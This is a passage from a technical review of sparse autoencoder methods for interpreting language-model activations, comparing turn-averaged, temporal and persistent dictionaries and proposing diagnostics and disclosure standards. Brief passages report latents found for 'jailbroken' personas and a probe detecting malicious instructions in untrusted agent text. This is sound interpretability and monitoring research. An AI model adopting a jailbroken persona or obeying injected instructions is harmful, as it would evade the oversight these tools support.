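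If half of the 500 million tokens lie past position 16,384, the rare feature fires about 2,500 times. The other half should come from the original sample, so the dictionary doesn't lose what it already represents.

New features also need latents. In a finished dictionary, these must be either dead latents or live ones that change their meaning, which would invalidate the live latents' existing descriptions. The team can avoid this by freezing the old latents and training a few thousand additional ones on the reconstruction error that remains in long texts. But frozen latents that misfire at deep positions will keep misfiring, so this method suits a dictionary whose reconstructions are already good at those positions. If the dictionary uses a fixed firing threshold, the team should also recalculate it after fine-tuning.

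### Averaging over a turn

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson change what counts as a training example. They average the activations over the n tokens of one turn in a conversation,

x̄ = (1/n) Σ x_t

and train an otherwise ordinary SAE to minimise ‖x̄ − dec(enc(x̄))‖², where enc is the encoder and dec the decoder.

A feature with strength a on a fraction f of the turn's tokens has strength fa in the average, so a feature that lasts for the whole turn keeps its full strength. If it appears on only one token out of 168, roughly the average turn length here, its strength falls to a/168. Its contribution to the squared error then falls by a factor of about 28,000, so learning it barely reduces the SAE's error.

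The experiments use layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and the assistant's turns from a large collection of chats. Each dictionary has 32,768 latents, with an average of 128 active per example. The chats provide 266 million single tokens for the ordinary SAE and 1.58 million averaged turns for the turn-averaged SAE, which processed them three times. At 16-bit precision, the single tokens take up 1.9 TB and the averages about 11 GB. Averaging therefore saves storage and SAE training compute, but the language model still has to process every token.

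Another weakness is the small number of examples: 48 different turns per latent, while Koriagin and colleagues found that ordinary dictionaries needed about 1,250 different activations per latent. Turn averages probably repeat less than single-token activations, so fewer may be enough, but the dictionary is still likely to learn rare turn-level features poorly.

Two hybrid designs also keep the detail of individual tokens. The decoupled design trains one SAE on x̄ and another on the difference x_t − x̄. Its drawback is that changing a turn-level latent shifts every token equally and leaves the differences unchanged, so researchers can't trace effects from one SAE to the other. The nested design is a single SAE whose first h latents also have to reconstruct the average:

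L = Σ ‖dec(enc(x_t)) − x_t‖² + α ‖dec_h(enc(x̄)) − x̄‖²

Here dec_h uses only the first h latents. In the main version, h is half the dictionary and α is 1.

The table gives the squared error as a fraction of the squared norm on held-out turns, so a reconstruction of all zeros would score 1.

| Dictionary | Latents | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 32,768 | 0.097 | 1.799 |
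| Per-token | 32,768 | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 16,384 + 16,384 | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Nested | 8,192 + 24,576 | 0.120 | 0.169 |
| Decoupled | 16,384 + 16,384 | 0.128 | 0.212 |

On single tokens, the turn-averaged dictionary is worse than no reconstruction at all. The nested dictionary's error on single tokens is only 3% higher than the per-token dictionary's, and on turn averages it comes much closer than the per-token dictionary to matching the turn-averaged one.

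### Complete descriptions and distinctive ones

Der and colleagues then tested how well the active latents describe a turn. For per-token and nested dictionaries, they scored each latent by either the sum of its values over the turn or its largest value, and listed the 128 latents with the highest scores. A language model summarized each of 2,000 held-out turns under 24 headings, such as topic, tone and certainty. A judge model chose which of two lists of latent descriptions covered the summary more completely. In a separate test, the judge tried to pick the text that matched a list from ten options.

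| Dictionary and scoring | Coverage comparisons won | Embedding similarity | Right text chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 87.9% | 0.663 | 73.9% |
| Per-token, largest value | 67.0% | 0.617 | 95.0% |
| Per-token, sum | 60.2% | 0.647 | 87.0% |
| Nested, sum | 31.5% | 0.658 | 70.6% |
| Nested, largest value | 3.4% | 0.640 | 57.3% |

Turn averages give the most complete descriptions, but per-token latents are much better for telling texts apart, because rare words and details identify a text. The 87.9% win rate is an average over all four competing lists, including the weak nested ones. Against the per-token list with the largest values, the turn-averaged list won 79.7% of the time.

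The size of the advantage depends heavily on which model is the judge and whether the researchers write the start of its answer, a common way to control the format. In the same comparison, Claude Sonnet preferred turn averages 83.1% of the time when Der and colleagues let it write the whole answer, but only 49.1% of the time, no better than chance, when they wrote the start. The effect was reversed for the smaller Claude Haiku, which preferred turn averages 62.7% of the time when it wrote the whole answer and 82.7% when they wrote the start. They regard starting the judge's answer as unreliable and use Sonnet without it.

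Turn averages also score highest on embedding similarity, a numerical comparison of the descriptions with the summary. The summed nested list scores second, although it lost most of the judge's comparisons. The evidence that turn averages do best is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much better they are.

### Whether a missing concept has a latent

In the tests on two documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, the per-token lists missed macroeconomics and computer graphics. Der and colleagues picked these documents by hand from about 50, so the tests show that such gaps occur, but not how often.

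They are also weak evidence of which latents the dictionary contains, because ranking by summed values can leave relevant ones out of the top 128. For example, a computer graphics latent that fires at 5 on 20 tokens of a 30,000-token paper would have a sum of 100, while a latent for academic prose that fires at 0.1 on every token would have a sum of 3,000.

Another experiment in the paper shows how much the search method matters. When the researchers traced the causes of a repetitive answer in a 14-turn conversation, they found no per-token latent for attempts to override safety rules. In a separate search, they compared responses written under instructions to be harmful with responses written under instructions to be helpful, and found several per-token latents for "jailbroken" personas. One was about 200 times as active on the harmful responses. These results don't contradict each other,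 because the two searches used dictionaries from different layers. The second result shows that training on single tokens can produce latents for behaviour that extends over a whole response.

Sampling latents directly from the dictionary is a better test of which latents form. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Token Scale*. They trained ordinary SAEs and SAEs on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, using the same billion tokens for Qwen3.5-9B-Base. They then drew 1,000 latents at random from each dictionary. They counted a latent as high-level if at least six of ten texts that strongly activated it shared a concept that a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern couldn't explain. In the averaged dictionary, 34.8% of the sampled latents were high-level, compared with 17.2% in the ordinary one, so averaging changes which latents form.

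Wang and colleagues also trained an SAE to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk instead of reconstructing its own input. Only information the passages share, such as their subject, helps with this task. When they used its latents to match passages from the same document that had few words in common, the right passage was among the first five results 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best per-token dictionary.

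However, they ran the language model on each chunk separately, with positions restarting each time and no attention to the rest of the document, so none of these activations reflects more than 512 tokens of context. The dictionaries may detect lasting subjects well, but they can't have learned features that depend on more distant text.

To look for such features with averages, it makes more sense to run the model on the whole transcript and average its activations over short spans. If the folder conflict feature fires on 10 tokens of a 50-token turn, averaging over the turn keeps a fifth of its strength, but averaging over a 30,000-token transcript keeps only a three-thousandth. Even over short spans, averaging discards token order and the exact place where the conflict arose.

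### Temporal SAEs

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) still trains on single tokens but adds a loss that compares neighbouring tokens. It assigns 20% of the latents to a high-level group and the rest to a low-level group. The high-level latents have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and the full dictionary has to reconstruct it with the remaining detail.

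For a batch of N pairs of adjacent tokens, the added loss is

−(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp s(zᵢ, zᵢ′) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ, zⱼ′) ]

plus the same expression with the two tokens of each pair swapped. Here zᵢ holds the high-level latents on a token, zᵢ′ those on the token before it, and s is cosine similarity. The loss is low when a token's high-level latents resemble those of its own neighbour more than those of tokens in other pairs. Comparing across pairs rules out the trivial solution in which the same latents fire on everything.

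Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 16,000 latents for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma, their dictionary had an FVE of 0.75, compared with 0.76 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. Its high-level latents changed more smoothly across tokens than its low-level ones. A latent's largest jump between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the activation, averaged 0.10 for the high-level latents and 0.15 for the low-level ones. Small sets of latents from the new dictionary predicted the subject of an exam question better than those from ordinary dictionaries, and were at most slightly worse at predicting parts of speech.

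The separation into steady and changeable latents is less reliable than these results suggest. On Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues measured jumps of 0.09 for high-level latents and 0.17 for low-level ones. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their own version on the same model and found the reverse, 0.18 for high-level and 0.11 for low-level. Their Gemma results agreed with the original.

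The extra loss requires the previous token's activation for every training example, so batches have to be smaller to fit in the same memory. The buffer also has to store and shuffle pairs instead of single tokens.

The method assumes that high-level content stays nearly constant throughout a text. This fits a document's subject but not a conflict that appears on a few tokens. A low-level latent could still represent such a feature, but the added loss doesn't help that latent form. Training on longer texts doesn't change this, since the loss compares only adjacent tokens.

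Bhalla and colleagues also tried comparing each token with a random one from up to about 25 positions earlier. On Pythia, this raised accuracy by 11 percentage points at identifying which question a token came from, lowered it by 10 points on parts of speech, and hardly changed it on the subject. They did not test distances of thousands of positions, which might favour features that last even longer.

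### Predictable and new parts

Lubana and colleagues take a different approach in *Priors in Time*. They found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation, and therefore divide each activation into a part that the past predicts and a part that is new:

x_t ≈ D(p_t + n_t)

An attention layer computes p_t from earlier activations, using the current activation to select among them. An ordinary sparse encoder then computes n_t from the remainder, x_t − D p_t. The loss is the squared error of the combined reconstruction, with a sparsity constraint on n_t only.

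After training on Gemma-2-2B activations from a billion tokens, the method explained 79% of the variance on web text, the same as a BatchTopK dictionary. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 17% of the variance on its own, compared with 66% for the new part. The predictable part can be large but explain little variance because it mostly captures content that changes little from token to token.

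Lubana and colleagues separated slow and fast changes in the activations and measured their similarity to each set of latents. The predictable part scored 0.75 on slow changes and 0.18 on fast ones, while ordinary SAEs scored at most 0.37 and 0.54. In chats, only the predictable part clearly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's.

All these comparisons used short texts: stories of up to about 150 tokens, chats cut to 350, and artificial sequences of up to about 500. The method captured slow changes over a few hundred tokens, but these comparisons did not test whether it works over 20,000.

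The main drawback is that the predictable part is hard to interpret, because it has no sparsity limit and so doesn't give a short list of latents to read. Luo and colleagues estimate that the attention layer adds about a billion parameters for a dictionary of 16,000 latents. Training also needs unbroken sequences, so the pipeline can't shuffle tokens individually. In Llama models, the new part often produced the whole reconstruction until Lubana and colleagues switched it from TopK to BatchTopK. At a deeper layer of Llama, the predictable part never became dominant.

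In the folder example, the instruction might persist in the predictable part. The conflict doesn't exist until the delete command, so it would probably first appear in the new part. An ordinary sparse encoder handles that part and still needs enough examples from long transcripts to form a latent for the conflict.

### Letting each latent set its own timescale

Luo and colleagues object that both methods decide in advance which part of the dictionary should carry lasting information. In their version, each latent j has a state h that combines its previous value with its current activation:

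h_j(t) = r_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − r_j) a_j(t)

The decoder reconstructs the activation from these states. Training sets r_j, the one added parameter per latent, so a latent becomes slow only if carrying its value forward reduces the error. On Gemma-2-2B, FVE was 0.73, the same as for BatchTopK.

In a test on agent transcripts, a probe was trained at the end of a span of untrusted text to detect a malicious instruction within it, and the same probe was then applied up to 350 tokens later. Its performance soon fell towards chance on ordinary latents but held up better on the slowest 1% of the new latents. However, the slow latents were harder to describe, with an automated interpretability score of 0.79 compared with 0.89 for the fast ones.

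The state alone can't carry information across a long transcript. Luo and colleagues trained on sequences of 256 tokens and capped r_j at 0.999. At that cap, a stored value halves about every 700 tokens, and only about two billionths of it would remain after 20,000 tokens. To represent an instruction from that far back, the latent would have to fire again on the language model's current activation, so the dictionary would still need training examples from deep positions.

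## Checking a dictionary and recording how it was sampled

Someone who downloads a dictionary usually gets its weights, a few average scores and an incomplete account of how the developers collected its training activations. Five tests can fill in much of the missing detail and show which tokens the dictionary handles badly.

The tests require a few hundred long texts of the kind the user cares about, such as agent transcripts, and five values for each token: its position in its own document, its norm, the squared error, the number of latents that fire and the change in prediction loss. Every group's squared error should be divided by the same reference variance, measured on ordinary tokens, because dividing by each group's own variance can produce strange scores, such as the FVE of −184 in the section on norms.

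### Error, L0 and delta loss by position

Group the positions into ranges that double in width (1, 2–3, 4–7 and so on) up to the training context length, and plot the averages. In a healthy residual-stream dictionary, error starts near zero, rises quickly over the first few tokens and then flattens. Other patterns point to particular faults:

- A spike at position 1 alone usually means that training left out first tokens. This is harmless if users leave those activations unchanged.
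- If error and L0 rise together long after the first hundred tokens, latents are probably misfiring.
- If error rises while L0 stays flat, the dictionary probably lacks directions for something that late tokens contain. Under TopK, L0 is fixed, so a flat curve says nothing about misfiring.
- If delta loss rises while error stays flat, the errors at late positions probably lie in directions that the model relies on.

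If reconstructions replace the activations at every position, the delta loss at position 900 also reflects errors at the 899 positions before it. Replacing one range of positions at a time, and measuring the loss only within that range, mostly avoids this.

The change in loss is also noisy. If it has a standard deviation of 0.5 between tokens, estimating its average to within 0.01 (two standard errors) takes about 10,000 independent tokens. Three hundred texts supply only 1,200 tokens at positions 4 to 7, so the early position ranges need additional short texts.

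### The same measurements by norm

The next step is to measure error separately on tokens whose norm is more than five times the median. If their error is larger than their squared norm, the dictionary was probably trained without them. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, a GPT-2 dictionary trained with a norm filter had an FVU of 9% on ordinary tokens and 353% on all tokens.

The opposite fault, a tiny error on the outliers and a large one elsewhere, suggests that the outliers dominated training or at least dominate the score. On outlier tokens, about 63 of the 64 active latents in each of three standard dictionaries were at least slightly aligned with PC1, the main outlier direction.

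This test can recover a setting that the developers didn't publish. *Qwen-Scope* does not give its norm cutoff, but Delisle and Tan scored three of its dictionaries for Qwen3-8B with and without the outliers. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Layer | FVU, all tokens | FVU, outliers removed | FVU along PC1, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.02 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 18 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
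| 30 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.0002 |

At layer 30, the dictionary reconstructs the outlier direction almost perfectly, which is hard to explain unless the outliers were in its training data. Outlier norms are 10 to 20 times the median at layer 30 and more than 20 times the median at layers 7 and 18, so the filter probably removed outliers at layers 7 and 18 but not at layer 30. The all-token score in the table is also misleading, because it makes the layer 7 dictionary look useless and the layer 30 one look excellent, though they do about equally well on ordinary tokens.

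### Special tokens and sinks

The third test groups tokens by identity: BOS, each turn marker, and any delimiters that the earlier check flagged as attention sinks. It replaces the activations of one group at a time with the dictionary's reconstructions and measures the loss at the tokens that follow, where a damaged sink does harm. If the relative error is small but the later loss rises a lot, users should leave that group's activations unchanged.

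If a dictionary's error on a turn marker is several times its error on ordinary words, its training data probably included few examples of that marker. This shortage matters if the marker's activation varies between conversations, but it can be deliberate. For the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues put chat markers around ordinary documents and trained on every position except the prefix that opens the user's turn. Activations at that prefix have a much larger norm, and the prefix is the same in every document.

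Printing the tokens that a mask removes is worthwhile, because a mask can silently miss its target. Delisle and Tan dropped the first token slot of each row for Gemma-2-2B, using texts of up to 512 tokens, and the first principal component's share of the variance stayed at 71%. Also dropping special tokens by identity reduced it to 12%. The likely reason is that padding at the start of each row moved BOS out of the first slot.

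The test is worth repeating without BOS if some users will run the model that way. Dropping the first position works well for Llama-3.1-8B with BOS, but without BOS it lowers PC1's share only from 98% to 91%. Large outliers must therefore also occur later in the text.

### Past the training length

The fourth test extends the position curves to the longest text the dictionary will be used on. A sharp rise in error and L0 just after the training length, as in GPT-2 small, suggests position signals that the dictionary was not trained on. A gradual rise is harder to interpret, since late activations may be harder to reconstruct anyway. Running the same tokens with their context cut to the training length shows how much of the rise depends on the longer context.

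The published L0 is a poor baseline for this test. Llama Scope's dictionaries average 50 active latents on their training text, but Delisle and Tan measured averages of 29 to 35 across six of the dictionaries on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. A comparison with the published figure would therefore miss a rise from 33 to 50 on long transcripts, an increase of about 50%.

The test also depends on knowing the dictionary's training context length. Delisle and Tan ran a public Pythia-160M dictionary on windows of up to 2,049 tokens and found nearly constant error outside PC1. According to *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, the research group EleutherAI states a training context of 2,049 tokens for its Pythia-160M dictionaries. If Delisle and Tan used one of these, their result covers only lengths used in its training.

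### Latents that fire early and late

The last test compares how individual latents fire early and late in long documents. Each document contributes equal numbers of tokens from an early range, such as positions 100 to 1,000, and a late range, such as positions past 16,384. The test then counts, for each latent, the documents in which the latent fires only in the early sample and those in which it fires only in the late one. Counting documents prevents one long burst of firing from deciding the result.

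Suppose a latent fires only at late positions in 20 documents, and there are no documents where it fires only at early positions. If the two patterns were equally likely, the probability of this would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. In a dictionary with 65,536 latents, we would expect fewer than one to show this result by chance.

The next step is to read examples of the latents that pass. If a latent fires on most late tokens regardless of the text, but its description is about something other than position, it is probably responding to position. If it fires on a coherent set of late tokens that its description doesn't cover, it needs a new description. Comparing early and late examples is also useful for latents that fire equally often in both, since their meaning can change even when their frequency doesn't. The model may have late features even if this test finds no late latents,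 because the test can't detect features missing from the dictionary.

Position latents may be harder to find in Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues penalised latents that fire very often, and report that this can eliminate every latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens. Many position-tracking latents in the first Gemma Scope fired more often than that. The position signal may now be spread over many latents that fire less often, or left in the reconstruction error. They measured firing rates on sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a latent that fired on less than 10% of those tokens could fire far more often at later positions.

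### How standard scores hide these faults

An average over all tokens can hide poor reconstruction of rare ones. If turn markers make up one token in 500 and the dictionary fails completely to reconstruct them, an FVU of 0.200 rises only to 0.2016. Averages can also hide differences between types of text. When Lieberum and colleagues split delta loss by source, Gemma Scope did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. They suspect this is because the training text was mostly English.

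Outliers distort the average in another way. If PC1 holds a share w of the variance, then

FVU = w · FVU(PC1) + (1 − w) · FVU(rest)

The overall FVU can therefore be low even when the error outside PC1 is large, as in the earlier Qwen-2.5-7B example. Delisle and Tan measured an FVU of 12% overall and 27% outside PC1 for one Gemma Scope 2 dictionary in the middle of Gemma 3 1B.

The problem also affects rankings of latents, which researchers often base on how much the prediction loss rises when they remove each latent. In five models, at least 43 of the top 50 latents on average had no match in a second training run. Leaving out latents with a squared cosine of 0.01 or more with PC1 raised the share with a match to at least 77.5%, without retraining.

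Evaluation also tends to repeat the choices made in training. McDougall and colleagues score Gemma Scope 2 on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, masking the start, end and padding tokens. Google DeepMind (2025) recommends the same dictionaries for auditing and debugging AI agents, but 1,024 tokens is only 2% of a 50,000-token transcript, so the published scores can't reveal faults in the other 98%.

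The formula for explained variance can also differ between papers. Llama Scope defines it as one minus the squared error divided by the squared norm, without subtracting the mean activation. If the mean accounts for half of the average squared norm and the dictionary leaves 30% of the true variance unexplained, this formula gives 85%, while the usual one gives 70%.

### What published recipes disclose

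The table compares the main recipes since 2024, including two suites from 2026, *Qwen-Scope* and Qwen3-Instruct SAE. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Qwen3-Instruct SAE, a set of dictionaries for Qwen's chat models. "Not stated" means that the paper's account of training doesn't give that detail.

| Recipe | Positions dropped | Context length | Norm treatment | Shuffle |
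|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Gao and colleagues | None reported; first position kept | 64 | Each activation centred and scaled to length one | Not stated |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | One fixed factor | Not stated |
| Llama Scope, He and colleagues | Beginning and end of text | 1,024, truncated | One fixed factor per site | Buffer, reshuffled at regular intervals |
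| Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues | BOS, end of sequence, padding | Not stated; 1,024 in evaluation | One fixed factor per site | Buckets of about a million |
| Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues | Apparently as in Gemma Scope | Not stated; 1,024 in evaluation | One fixed factor per site | As in Gemma Scope |
| *Qwen-Scope* | No position rule stated; the norm filter removes many first tokens | Not stated | Drops extreme norms; cutoff not stated | Not stated |
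| Qwen3-Instruct SAE, He and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated; 1,024 in evaluation | Not stated | Not stated |

The most serious omission is context length, which only two of the seven recipes give. Without it, a user can't tell where the fourth test should begin.

When the Qwen3-Instruct team steers the model with a latent, it changes every position except the first, but it doesn't say whether it also left that position out of training. To train the firing thresholds, the team uses a smoothing bandwidth of 0.001, the same as Gemma Scope. Lieberum and colleagues chose that value for activations scaled to a mean squared norm of one, so readers can't tell whether the setting is equivalent without knowing the scale of the Qwen activations. The dictionaries describe chat models but were trained on educational web pages, which may have included few chat markers or none.

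Records outside the papers don't always include the sampling details. The model card by McDougall and colleagues for the Gemma 3 4B chat dictionaries gives widths and L0 but no context length, dropped positions or norm treatment. In one place it lists the 270-million-parameter base model as their source, apparently a copying error. Among the public Pythia dictionaries, one release gives no training budget, while another gives the number of steps, the batch size and a context length of 128.

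*DLM-Scope* (2026) is clearer about positions. It studies diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens, and trains on every valid position in contexts of 2,048 tokens. It trains one dictionary on masked positions and another on unmasked ones, so users know which kind of token each dictionary is for.

### A specification for long transcripts

Suppose a team wants to train a dictionary on a chat model's activations from agent transcripts that average 50,000 tokens. The model uses rotary position encoding, and each activation has 4,096 coordinates. The specification below follows from the earlier sections, but nobody has trained a dictionary this way, so the numbers are starting points.

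| Setting | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 30% of activations from transcripts, 70% from ordinary documents and chats | Puts about 20% of the sample past position 16,384 |
| Context | Whole documents, one per input, with BOS and the model's own chat format | Keeps early instructions available at late positions |
| Positions dropped | Padding, the first position, repeated copies of a fixed system prompt, and any other nearly constant outliers | These add almost nothing to learn |
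| Positions kept | A random eighth of the rest in every document, including turn and tool markers | Draws on more texts without changing the mix |
| Norm | Filter at ten times the median if the outliers form a separate group; then subtract the mean and divide by one factor | Removes outliers before they can shift the mean |
| Size of sample | 2 billion activations, each used once | Includes 96,000 transcripts |
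| Dictionary | 524,288 latents, BatchTopK | Suits features that occur once in 500,000 sampled tokens |
| Buffer | 6.4 million activations, half refilled at a time, batches of 4,096 | At most about four tokens per transcript in a batch |
| Loss weights | Equal for all tokens | Keeps the benefit of oversampling |

Each transcript supplies about 6,250 activations, so 96,000 transcripts supply 600 million, about 400 million of them deep. A feature that fires on one deep token in 100,000 fires about 4,000 times in this sample. By the rule of thumb from Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, that feature has a roughly even chance of getting a latent if nearly all latents stay alive.

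Most of the computation goes to running the language model, which has to process 16 billion tokens to supply 2 billion activations. The buffer takes about 52 GB at 16-bit precision. A team with less computing power could keep a quarter of the positions instead of an eighth. That halves the tokens to process, but it also halves the number of transcripts and doubles the buffer size needed for the same mixing.

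After training, the team should set the firing threshold on the same mix of positions and run all five tests on several hundred held-out transcripts. The team could also train a second dictionary on the same tokens, with at most 1,023 tokens of context before each, to see whether the long inputs were worth the extra compute.

### Settings to publish with a dictionary

Most of the following fits in a short configuration file, and a release of any size should include it:

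- **Versions:** the exact language model, tokenizer, dataset and code. The code for *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* pins all of these.
- **Texts:** each source's share of the sampled activations, the distribution of document lengths, and any chat format.
- **Context:** the maximum length, whether long documents were truncated or cut into windows, whether short ones were packed, and whether attention could cross document boundaries.
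- **Positions:** whether inputs began with BOS, every rule for dropping tokens, and the share that each rule removed.
- **Depth:** the share of the sample in each range of preceding tokens from the same document.
- **Norms:** the mean and scale factor, and any filter's formula, cutoff and share of tokens removed at each layer.
- **Amount:** the number of activations, how many were different, and how many documents they came from.
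- **Shuffling:** the order of the texts, the buffer size, the activations kept per document, the refill rule and the batch size.
- **Sparsity:** the training rule, the threshold for later use, and the tokens that determined it.
- **Evaluation:** the text lengths and masks, the formula for variance explained, and the positions at which reconstructions replaced activations.
- **Results by group:** error, L0 and delta loss by position, norm and special token, including positions past the training length.
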